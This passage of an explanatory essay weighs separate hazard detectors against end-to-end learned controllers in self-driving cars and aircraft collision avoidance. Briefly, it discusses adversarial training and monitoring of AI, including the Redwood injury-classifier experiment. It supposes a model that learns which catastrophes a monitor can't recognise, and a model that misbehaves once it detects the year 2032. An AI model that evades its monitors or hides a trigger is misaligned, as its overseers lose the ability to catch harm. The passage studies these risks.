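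The filter uses the model to subtract the effect of each action. If the actuator is stronger than expected, some of that effect remains in the estimation error, so the error depends on the actions. The controller responds to the error, which changes the next action and adds to the error again. Testing the filter on recorded data and the controller on true states would not reveal this loop. Engineers can often restore much of the margin by tuning the filter with the controller in mind, though this makes the estimates somewhat less accurate. End-to-end training does not guarantee robustness in general either, so Doyle's result is a stronger argument for testing the connected system than for replacing the two parts with one.

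### Estimating first or training for the decision

A wrong model also affects whether estimation should come first at all. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three ways to make a decision w when its cost c(w, z) depends on an unknown outcome z:

1. Estimate-then-optimise fits a probability model to past outcomes by maximum likelihood, then chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under that model.
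2. Integrated estimation uses the same model but chooses its parameters so that the resulting decisions would have cost the least on the past data.
3. Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the decision that would have cost the least on the past data.

The first resembles a separated design, the second a jointly trained system with a readable intermediate stage, and the third an end-to-end model with no such stage. The measure is *regret*, the difference in true expected cost between the chosen decision and the best one.

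One of the paper's test problems is the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before it knows demand. Each unsold item costs 1 and each item short costs 5. The best order leaves a 1/(1 + 5) chance of running short, the same ratio of costs as in the braking rule. If demand is Gaussian, this order is the mean plus 0.97 standard deviations.

Suppose demand for a single product has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the best order is 3.97. If the model wrongly fixes the standard deviation at 5, estimate-then-optimise finds the right mean but gives an order of 7.84. Integrated estimation gives the right order, but only by estimating mean demand at −0.87, which is absurd. Joint training can therefore improve the decision by making the readable output less accurate, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to inspect that output or use it in another system.

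When the model is correct, the ranking reverses. Near the best decision, regret grows with the square of the error in the estimated parameter:

regret ≈ ½ × curvature × (estimate − true value)²

Given enough data, maximum likelihood has the smallest spread of errors that a well-behaved estimator can achieve, a limit known as the Cramér-Rao bound. The other methods use the data only through its effect on costs, so they ignore some of the information in it. For the single product with the right standard deviation, they estimate one point in the upper part of the demand distribution, while maximum likelihood uses every observation to estimate the mean. A standard calculation shows that, for large samples, their average regret is about 2.2 times that of maximum likelihood.

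Elmachtoub and colleagues prove more than a difference in average regret. With a correct model and in the limit of large samples, estimate-then-optimise is no more likely than integrated estimation to exceed any given level of regret, and integrated estimation is no more likely than sample averaging to do so. All three regrets shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. With a wrong model, the regret from sample averaging still shrinks to zero, but the other two may level off above zero, with estimate-then-optimise at least as high as integrated estimation. The proofs require independent examples, smooth expected costs and a unique best solution.

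The experiments followed the same pattern with as few as 10 to 50 examples. The main newsvendor test had five products, with one unknown parameter setting the mean demand for all of them. Estimate-then-optimise had the lowest regret when the assumed spread was right and the highest when it was wrong, and the ranking changed gradually as the team made the model less accurate. The pattern also held when the team limited total stock, when demand depended on observed features, and in a test of investment portfolios. These were artificial problems in which the team knew the true distribution, so they illustrate the theorem but don't show how often real models are accurate enough for estimate-then-optimise to have the lowest regret.

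The result applies only partly to control. Braking changes what the camera records next, whereas ordering stock doesn't change the demand. The theorem also covers a single decision, not a sequence in which later actions can correct earlier ones. It compares methods on equal data, but a separate detector can also learn from labelled images that come with no record of actions or costs. Finally, it concerns average regret as data accumulates, which may be a poor guide to rare collisions.

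Still, it raises the useful question of whether the first stage's model can describe everything that matters to the decision. A box around a pedestrian doesn't show where she is looking, so a planner's model based on boxes is probably wrong in this sense, and joint training could help. A larger model may be closer to correct, but Elmachtoub and colleagues warn that its extra parameters are harder to estimate from limited data, so a small, wrong model can do better. The risk-weighted training that Corso and colleagues used for their aircraft detector is a compromise between separate and joint training.

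### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners offer a direct comparison between declaring a threat first and deciding about the threat and the response together. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide, tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how it works:

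1. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines to estimate the time until they are closest and the distance between them at that point.
2. If both are small, it declares that an alert is necessary.
3. It models a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a pilot delay of five seconds followed by an acceleration of 0.25 g, and picks the direction that gives more separation.
4. It picks the gentlest vertical speed in that direction that gives enough separation.

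The first two steps in TCAS detect the hazard without considering which manoeuvres are available, and the later steps assume that pilots respond in one particular way. In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had told one to climb and the other to descend, but the pilot of the first followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. TCAS's rules didn't allow it to reverse its instructions, which would have prevented the collision.

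ACAS X, a successor that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing with Lincoln Laboratory and others, treats "no alert" as one of the possible actions. Its designers assign a large cost to a near-collision, a small cost to an alert, and further costs to reversing or strengthening an earlier instruction. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The expected cost is then

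Q(s, a) = cost of a + average of V(s′)

where V(s′) is the cost of the best action in the next state. A computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, filling in a table of costs for every state and action. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second, looks up the costs and chooses the cheapest action. It alerts the pilot only if some instruction has a lower expected cost than staying silent, so the alert threshold depends on what the pilot can still do.

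Neither TCAS nor ACAS X learned from labelled hazards. ACAS X still has a separate stage that estimates positions and speeds from sensor data, so it is not an end-to-end design. Only the judgement about whether the other aircraft is a threat is now part of choosing an action. The separate estimator lets engineers add new sensors, such as satellite positioning or cameras, without redesigning the rest. They can also change the system's behaviour by loading a new table, without changing the code. TCAS is harder to adapt, and *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) identifies both its advisory logic and its limited support for new surveillance inputs as problems.

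In a simplified version of ACAS X, the combined optimisation may favour waiting when another aircraft is at nearly the same altitude but still some way off, because the aircraft might drift apart or the better direction to move might become clear. The system also gives no alert when a collision is less than five seconds away. A hazard detector would give its strongest warning then, but this version assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert could not help. The full system allows for a range of response times, including faster ones.

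In simulations, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47 per cent and the overall alert rate by 40 per cent compared with TCAS. The table shows some of the underlying results. The first row gives the chance of a near-collision as a share of the chance with no avoidance system, and the other rows give numbers of alerts.

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining collision risk | 0.0896 | 0.0480 |
| Alerts, planned vertical separation of 500 feet | 42,079 | 18,598 |
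| Alerts, planned vertical separation of 1,000 feet | 2,023 | 444 |
| Alerts, approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

The risk with ACAS X was 54 per cent of the risk with TCAS, although Kochenderfer and colleagues give that figure as the safety improvement. In one encounter with a planned separation of 500 feet, TCAS told the pilot to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, reversed the instruction to a climb two seconds later, and then told the pilot to level off. ACAS X issued a single instruction, "Do not descend", which probably matched what the pilot already intended.

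Moving a detector's threshold normally reduces either misses or false alarms while increasing the other, so a reduction in both is good evidence that ACAS X makes better use of its information. The reduction doesn't show how much of the gain came from optimising the alert together with the manoeuvre, because ACAS X also replaced a fixed model of pilots and aircraft with a probabilistic one. The team tuned the system over six rounds on the same kinds of simulated and recorded encounters used to assess it, which may overstate the improvement.

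The extra alerts on parallel approaches resulted from an incomplete model. Aircraft on these approaches fly close together on purpose and are rarely in danger, but the designers had not included the procedure in the model they used for optimisation. Joint optimisation did not protect against this omission, because the computer calculated the best actions for a world in which such traffic was more dangerous than it is.

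In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), the laboratory's James Kuchar also called TCAS "extremely successful but also very rigid" and said it tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, as they now do more often than in the 1980s. ACAS X was still being tested there at the time and had been through millions of simulated near-misses.

### Checking the ACAS X table

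When one table combines the alert and the manoeuvre, engineers can't verify a threat rule by itself. The table is also too large to verify directly. It defines more than 29 million regions between stored points, which would lead to at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021). In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore worked out separately when each instruction is safe and compared the answers with the table.

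They define a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For an instruction to climb, they calculate the lowest path that still complies with it. The pilot accelerates upwards at the minimum rate a until reaching the required vertical speed, then holds that speed. If the aircraft starts with vertical speed v, its height gain during the first part is

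vt + ½at²

Every other path that complies is at least as high. The instruction is safe if another aircraft is always either more than 500 feet to the side of this lowest path or more than 100 feet below it.

Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, closing at 1,000 feet per second, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating at a quarter of g, the aircraft reaches that climb rate in 3.1 seconds, after climbing 39 feet, and needs another 2.4 seconds to gain 100 feet in total. To complete that climb before they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, the aircraft must start at least 6,050 feet apart. If the pilot waits five seconds before climbing, the distance rises to about 11,050 feet.

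Jeannin and colleagues proved the safe regions correct with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They wrote each region in two forms and proved them equivalent. The first form quantifies over every future moment, which makes correctness easier to prove. The second is a set of explicit inequalities that a computer can check quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses this work, notes that the first form would be too inefficient to run on a real aircraft.

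The team compared the table with these conditions at 648 billion combinations of aircraft states and earlier instructions. The comparison took a computer cluster about eight days. They counted a counterexample whenever the table's choice failed the condition but another choice would have met it. If each instruction had to remain safe for ever, there were about 15 billion counterexamples. Allowing for one later correction reduced the number to between 32 million and 899 million, or at most 0.14 per cent of the combinations, depending on assumptions about pilots' delays and accelerations. In roughly 11 to 14 billion other combinations, no available choice met the condition.

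These counts are not probabilities of a collision, because some combinations are much more common in flight than others. The conditions are also cautious, so failing one doesn't always mean danger, and the designers of ACAS X accept some risk to avoid disturbing pilots too often. But the comparison assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft and didn't cover the values that ACAS X interpolates between stored points. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test and not a verification.

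They also assumed that the other aircraft would keep a constant velocity. Cleaveland and colleagues replaced this assumption with a game in which the other aircraft can manoeuvre, much like the adversarial disturbance in reachability analysis. They proved that a safe response always exists from certain starting regions if the other aircraft can't out-manoeuvre the first, but this doesn't guarantee that the ACAS X table will select that response.

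The table's size is also a practical problem because avionics often have little memory. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) trains neural networks to reproduce smaller tables for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, and uses reachability analysis to verify that both are safe. The analysis can also find regions where the network's choice doesn't affect safety, so engineers can concentrate on the rest. These checks are feasible because the input is a short list of numbers, such as the distance between the aircraft and their vertical speeds. They don't establish whether the sensors and the estimator got those numbers right.

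## Does a separate detector withstand unfamiliar and hostile inputs?

A proof that a controller responds safely to reported positions is of little use if the reports are wrong. A detector that did well in testing can become unreliable through distribution shift, when a car encounters things that were rare in the training data, such as snow, a deer or an odd-looking lorry. It can also fail on an *adversarial input*, which somebody has designed to make a network give the wrong output. For example, a printed pattern can make a network misread the road.

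A low failure rate gives much less protection against an attacker than against chance. Suppose a detector fails on one image in a billion. At ten images a second, a car would encounter such an image about once every three years of continuous driving. An attacker who finds one could display it beside a busy road to every passing car.

### Unfamiliar scenes

Distribution shift can cause the detector, the planner or both to fail. Tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues give some idea of which failure is more common. They changed simulated routes in one respect at a time and looked closely at the four learned models that did best on familiar routes. When a change only required the car to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual, the combined score for driving quality and success fell by an average of 7 per cent. When the car needed a manoeuvre that was rare in training, such as waiting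 at a completely blocked road, the score fell by 54 per cent.

Some of the failures were in detection. Two models with explicit object detectors responded better to deer and zebras, whose legs look a little like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. But correct detection often made no difference. With unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, PlanT 2.0, the learned planner that received every object's true position, scored 12 out of 100, while the three models that used sensors scored 11, 12 and 23. Removing the traffic cones from some roadworks, but leaving the large warning sign, cut PlanT's score from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes when it detected cones, rather than when the lane was blocked.

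Changes in appearance alone can also make an end-to-end model perform worse. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to restyle each of 2,304 recorded scenes in ten ways, including heavy snow, dusk and motion blur. The road layout and the correct path stayed almost exactly the same, yet existing end-to-end planners often did much worse. The team then replaced the planners' vision networks with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and kept it frozen while training the rest. The new planners performed consistently in styles they had never trained on.

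Freezing the vision network prevents planner training from altering perception to exploit superficial cues, as the separated design does, but it doesn't provide a readable hazard report. DINOv3 was also trained on a far larger and more varied set of images than a driving dataset contains, which may account for much of the improvement.

### Detecting that a scene is unfamiliar

Engineers can add a monitor that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. This is called *out-of-distribution detection*. A common method fits a probability distribution to a network's internal features on the training images, then flags new images whose features are improbable. But an unfamiliar image, such as one with a strangely coloured sky, may be harmless, and a detector may miss a pedestrian in a scene that looks ordinary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous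 Systems* (2025) treats this check as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensor data, data flow, and the model's delays and outputs.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors on a separate perception model and an end-to-end planner. The perception model, LaneSegNet, maps lanes from camera images, and it failed if the lanes it found were off by more than half a metre on average. The planner, VAD, failed if its path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's or hit a road user that the human had avoided. The table gives the chance that a monitor scored a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

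| What the monitor used | Lane mapping | End-to-end planning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of internal features | 0.636 to 0.729 | 0.500 to 0.526 |
| Internal features, trained on labelled failures | 0.780 | 0.844 |
| Outputs, trained on labelled failures | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| Both, trained on labelled failures | 0.811 | 0.890 |

For the planner, "outputs" also includes the car's own motion and the driving command. Unfamiliarity gave some warning of mapping errors but almost none of planning errors. This supports monitoring perception separately, but only weakly, because the two models had different tasks and definitions of failure.

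The other rows count against a common argument for readable or accessible internal stages. Monitors that used only the model's inputs and outputs did at least as well as those with access to its internal features, and adding the features gave no clear improvement. However, the planner's path is closely related to its distance from the human's path, so the team also tested whether the monitors could predict when the planned path would come within a metre of another road user. They scored only about 0.70, with or without internal access. These were open-loop tests on standard validation data, so they don't show how well the monitors would work under a large distribution shift or whether an alarm would have prevented a crash. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) warns that open-loop gains in robustness often don't improve closed-loop safety.

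### What an attacker has to defeat

In a plain separated design, an attacker who can hide a pedestrian from the detector doesn't need to know anything about the planner, because the planner will act correctly on a false report. But fooling the detector in single images may not be enough. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and others in which attacks made a component miss more than 70 per cent of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system. That system tracked objects over time, so a few correct detections may have been enough for it to keep tracking an object.

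In a checked end-to-end design, the detector can be a second obstacle to an attacker. Suppose an attacker's pattern makes the policy propose a dangerous action half the time, and would make the check pass such an action a fifth of the time. As with redundant sensors, the benefit depends on whether the failures are independent. The attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time if they are, and up to 20 per cent if they coincide. If the check relies on the same camera and similar features as the policy, the attacker may be able to design one pattern that reliably fools both.

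The check also gives an attacker a second way to stop the car, since either making the policy brake or making the check raise a false alarm is enough. If these attacks succeed independently with probabilities of 50 and 20 per cent respectively, at least one succeeds 60 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), compared with 50 per cent without the check. A needless stop may be harmless on an empty street but dangerous on a motorway.

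In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three simulated driving systems by placing printed patterns in the scene. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of each system's neural network but not of its other software. Patterns meant to stop the car worked on all three systems. The team tried patterns meant to steer the car out of its lane on two systems, TCP and NEAT. These patterns changed the networks' predictions as intended, but the cars stayed in their lanes.

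The networks' predictions had to pass through conventional controllers and hand-written rules. For example, if the predicted path pointed too far from the next GPS waypoint, the system steered towards the waypoint instead. When the team switched off these rules, the attack succeeded against TCP but still failed against NEAT, probably because of its controller. The rules alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town.

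This is good evidence for a check that uses a different sensor, since the attacker couldn't alter the GPS signal. It is weaker evidence for hazard detectors in general, because the rules checked the route, not whether anything was in the way, and none of them overruled a needless stop. An attacker who knew the rules might also have designed the patterns differently.

A check inside the same network is more exposed to attack. Some end-to-end planners generate several paths and use a scoring component to choose among them. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes attacks on this component. On recorded drives, a printed pattern targeting the scoring component of one planner, DiffusionDrive, raised the share of cases with too short a time to collision from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent.

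Hostile inputs can also come from other drivers. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), the end-to-end planners UniAD and VAD performed well in steady traffic but notably worse when nearby vehicles drove aggressively. Even if a detector located those vehicles perfectly, deciding how to respond to them would still be hard.

None of these studies attacked a separated system and a matched end-to-end system under the same conditions. *AD²* (2026) points out that most attack research has targeted modular systems, so having more reported successful attacks doesn't mean they are easier to fool. Kapse also finds few studies that directly compare the two designs' robustness.

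### Searching for failures before release

If engineers could find the inputs that cause disasters, they could train the controller on them before release. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a formal model of this called "learning with catastrophes", in which a catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once.

In each episode, an agent interacts with its surroundings and produces a transcript of what it observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. A judge can examine any transcript and decide whether it is catastrophic. During training, engineers can consult the judge as often as they can afford, including about invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent does anything in the real world. The agent can't consult the judge while it is acting, because there is no time. Christiano measures performance by two separate numbers:

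1. the probability of a catastrophe
2. the total reward if there is no catastrophe

Separating hazard detection from action selection prevents a high reward from compensating for a catastrophe. The goal is to earn as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

With unlimited computing power, engineers could run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever they found a catastrophic transcript, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. If the learner is competent, this process ends, because it can't add more transcripts than the learner needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy. But the number of possible environments grows exponentially, so the search isn't feasible.

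*Adversarial training* replaces the full search with a second learner, the adversary, which controls the environment and receives a reward of 1 for each catastrophe it causes and −1 for each failed attempt. The agent goes into the real world only after surviving a set number of attempts in a row. Passing this test is reassuring only if the adversary is at least as effective at causing catastrophes as the real world is.

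The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. One reader objected that this assumption fails if the judge looks only at outcomes. Suppose a person falls from a bridge and lands 2 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. No action can prevent the collision, so under such a judge the car has no safe policy. Engineers can exclude such environments or have the judge assess the decision instead. Christiano's definition is closer to the second option, since a transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. But judging a decision requires knowing what the car could still have done, which is also the difficulty with hazard labels.

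Christiano suggested that people could judge weak AI systems. A more capable system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, so its judge would have to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system.

### The Redwood experiment

The AI safety group Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a task where failure harmed nobody (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model continued three-sentence story excerpts by one sentence, and the "catastrophe" was a new sentence in which a character was injured. The system was a checked design for text, in which a separate classifier scored each proposed sentence and the system drew another if the score was too high.

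The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, then had contractors search for injuries that it would pass. The contractors started by writing examples by hand. A language model produced paraphrases of successful ones, and later the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled the results, and the team retrained the classifier after each round. The table shows the effect of all three rounds:

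| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary generated text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

After training, attacks like those used in it took about twice as long, but finding a failure still took less than an hour. The classifier was no more reliable on ordinary text. The team had labelled 100,033 excerpts for that test, but there were only two misses, too few to measure a modest improvement.

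The low miss rate also depended on a very cautious threshold, at which the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This barely reduced quality, because the generator could produce another sentence, and people liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. A car can't replace the scene in front of it, so a detector that raised false alarms in a quarter of safe scenes would be unusable.

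Ziegler told Daniel Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022) that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes. He went further in September 2022 in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), posted under the name dmz, where he expressed regret for the positive tone of the first announcement. A team member had used the tool to write an example in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. Finding the example took about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave it a 0.1 per cent chance of containing an injury.

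Further analysis suggested that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent, it passed more than 99 per cent of the tool-assisted validation examples, most of which probably did contain injuries. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from recognising signs of the contractors' methods. He recommended retraining much more often and rewarding contractors for finding the most blatant failures rather than borderline ones. The classifier was also small, and the team didn't regard the experiment as proof that adversarial training can't work. The experiment is better evidence that a detector can resist the attacks it was trained on and still be vulnerable to others.

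### Estimating failures that nobody has found

An adversary that finds no failures leaves engineers unsure whether there are none or whether the search was too weak. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without first finding an input that causes one. The quantity is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

Here M is the model, D is a distribution of inputs, and C is a detector that returns 1 if M's action is catastrophic. Both M and C are neural networks, so engineers can treat them as one large network and calculate how D changes as it passes through each layer. Suppose C raises an alarm only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by random testing.

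The assumption of independence can be badly wrong, as it can for redundant sensors. The centre gives the example of a network that calculates the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and reports whether the results match. They always match, but a method that analyses the network one layer at a time may lose the information about how the first result was calculated, treat the two results as independent coin tosses, and estimate a 50 per cent chance of a match.

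The estimate also counts only the catastrophes that C recognises, and the centre doesn't yet know how to build a sound detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine each action, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger model. A detector that sometimes misses catastrophes could still be useful, since a model that deliberately causes harm would trigger it more often than a harmless one. But if C can never recognise some catastrophes, a model that had learned which ones could cause them while its estimated risk stayed near zero. False alarms are also a problem because they could easily outnumber the rare events the detector is meant to catch.

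The centre assumes that running C on every action would be too expensive, so C is a tool for training and testing the model. If engineers did use C to filter actions, it would block every catastrophe that the estimate covers. The formula does not measure the remaining risk, which would come from catastrophes that C misses and from any harm caused by blocking an action with no safe fallback.

Methods that search for failures have so far done better than methods that extrapolate to them. Wu and Hilton (2025) compared the two on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The search method, *importance sampling*, draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then weights each one to correct for how often it was drawn. For example, if an input has a probability of one in a billion but is drawn once in 100 attempts, each occurrence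 counts as one ten-millionth. The extrapolation method fitted a distribution to the scores from which the model picks its next word and used it to estimate the probability of the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate, though both methods beat ordinary random sampling.

More recent work also extrapolates from failures that engineers can observe. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* (2026) gradually alters a language model until failures are common, measures their frequency, and extrapolates back to the original model. The paper warns that this relationship is empirical and may not hold elsewhere. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of rare failures, the randomness in a model's answers to the same prompt. Even a harmful answer that is very unlikely each time will occur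 if people query the model billions of times a day.

Even an exact estimate would apply only to the distribution D. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on this research, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If D contains almost no signs of that year, the estimated risk is tiny, but the actual risk could become large when the date arrives. For a car, engineers would need a D that gives realistic weight to snow, deer and hostile patterns, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

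## What do self-driving developers build, and what do road records show?

Self-driving cars in commercial service encounter a real mix of weather, animals and odd behaviour that no test fully reproduces. Their records could show whether a separate hazard check makes a learned driving system safer, but only if we know which cars have one. Most public information about which cars do comes from companies describing their own products.

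### Waymo's model and its validation layer

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a model with two encoders. One combines camera, lidar and radar data over time, and outputs objects, their attributes and learned vectors. The other is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for rare scenes that take general knowledge to understand. A decoder uses both encoders' outputs to predict what other road users will do, map the road and generate paths for the car.

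Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane may be physically clear, so a detector that only finds obstacles in the lane would miss the hazard, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Hazard detection happens inside the driving model here, and there is no separate planner to receive its output.

Waymo trains the connected parts of its model together, so the model is end-to-end. Like UniAD, the model produces human-readable outputs, such as objects and road layout. A separate onboard layer then verifies each path, which makes the system a checked end-to-end design.

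Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) explains that the company moved away from many small models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, because nobody can maintain such "modular spaghetti" at scale. It also rejects pure end-to-end driving because engineers can't easily tell how such a system reaches its decisions. Waymo's system includes a validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from following it.

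That layer is itself partly learned, using techniques such as reinforcement learning, so Waymo needs statistical evidence that it works, rather than a proof like the one Jackson and colleagues gave for the 32-line checker. Waymo calls the layer independent, but in the December description the main model's decoder also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies heavily on those signals, a pedestrian the encoders miss could be absent from both the plan and the check.

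Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to search road logs and simulations for bad driving. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they may share some of its weaknesses.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, describes its DRIVE AV software as two stacks side by side, a safety-certified one for perception and planning and an end-to-end one. Alpamayo, the reasoning model whose training an earlier section described, runs on the end-to-end stack.

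At an industry summit in September 2026, Matt Cragun of NVIDIA said that each of the two stacks generates a path, and that an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and chooses one, according to a sponsored report in Japanese, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). The largest Alpamayo model has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car.

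This design checks the end-to-end system's path and takes any replacement from a complete second stack that separates hazard detection from action selection. If the arbiter rejects the end-to-end path, it can use the second stack's path and keep driving, whereas a simple safety filter may only be able to brake to a stop.

The arbiter can easily become the weakest part. Suppose each stack independently plans a dangerous path once in 1,000 situations, and the arbiter picks the wrong path in 1 per cent of the cases where only one is safe. Both paths are dangerous once in a million situations. Exactly one is dangerous about 2,000 times in a million, and the arbiter picks it in about 20 of those cases. The whole system therefore fails about 21 times in a million, which is nearly 50 times better than either stack alone. The arbiter causes almost all of these remaining failures, so improving it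 would help more than improving either stack.

Alpamayo can also output a short label for its intended maneuver, such as "yield" or "change lanes". NVIDIA suggests that a conventional planner could act on the label, or that an evaluator could check whether the planned path matches it. The check would catch a mismatch between the two, but would miss a mistaken maneuver if the label and path agreed.

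The two-stack software is on the road in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Kani notes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the CLA had the highest overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessor, tested in 2025. This is weak evidence for the architecture, because the score also covers how well the car protects people in a crash, and the rating doesn't compare the CLA with the same car running only one stack.

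### Mobileye's rule for disagreements

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance chips and software, keeps sensing, planning and acting separate. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes a design in which each stage has its own model or models, with hand-written safety rules added. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. A production car combines the camera subsystem with the radar and lidar subsystem.

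Redundant subsystems need a rule for what happens when they disagree. Three of them can vote on whether to brake, as in Mobileye's 2017 proposal, but voting doesn't work for locating the lane because they may give three different answers. Mobileye therefore gives them different jobs. A "primary" system predicts the lane, a "guardian" checks whether that prediction is valid, and a "fallback" supplies another prediction if the guardian rejects the first.

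Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each part fails independently with probability at most ε, the combination has an error of order ε². The result is easy to check, because the combination fails in only three cases:

1. The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
2. The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
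3. The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires at least two failures, so the total probability is about 3ε², the same as for a majority vote. If ε is one in 1,000, the combination fails about three times in a million. But if the guardian tends to make the same errors as the primary, and so accepts a fifth of them, the first case alone has a probability of 200 in a million. As with the redundant detectors discussed earlier, the benefit depends mainly on whether the components fail independently.

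The slides also argue against training one network on all the sensors together. In their example, the right answer is either +1 or −1, and each of three sensors is wrong with probability ε. Two are easy to learn from, but the third, which represents the camera, takes a long time T to learn.

A joint network learns the easy sensors first. When those sensors disagree, it has to guess, so its error is about ε. Only these rare disagreements provide much training signal for the camera, so the error stays at that level for about T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera separately. With ε at one in 1,000, the delay is a thousand times T. Three separately trained systems that vote would reach an error of about 3ε² without this delay.

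This explains how joint training can waste a good sensor. But the example is artificial, and its camera signal gives no partial clues to the answer. Engineers could also train each sensor's part of the network first and then join the parts. The argument therefore supports training sensors separately more than it supports separating detection from action.

In their slides, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also object that a network trained to imitate drivers will learn to roll through stop signs, because most drivers slow down without fully stopping. They call this preferring "common & incorrect" behaviour to "rare & correct". Mobileye's own network still has an additional output that produces control commands directly, which the company keeps as a less reliable, redundant component.

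### Tesla, Wayve and the case for one network

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, made the opposite case in a 2025 post, which Teslarati covered in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The blog qwagrox quotes his reasons. He argues that human values are hard to write down and easier to learn from data. He calls the boundary between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined", and says that training the whole network together avoids having to set that boundary in advance. He also expects one network to handle rare situations better as the data grows, and to run with a predictable delay.

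His example is a large puddle. The car can drive through it or move into the oncoming lane, which is usually dangerous but reasonable here because the road ahead is visibly clear. A separated design with a fixed interface could make the same choice only if its designers had thought to include the puddle's size in that interface and assign a penalty to driving through it.

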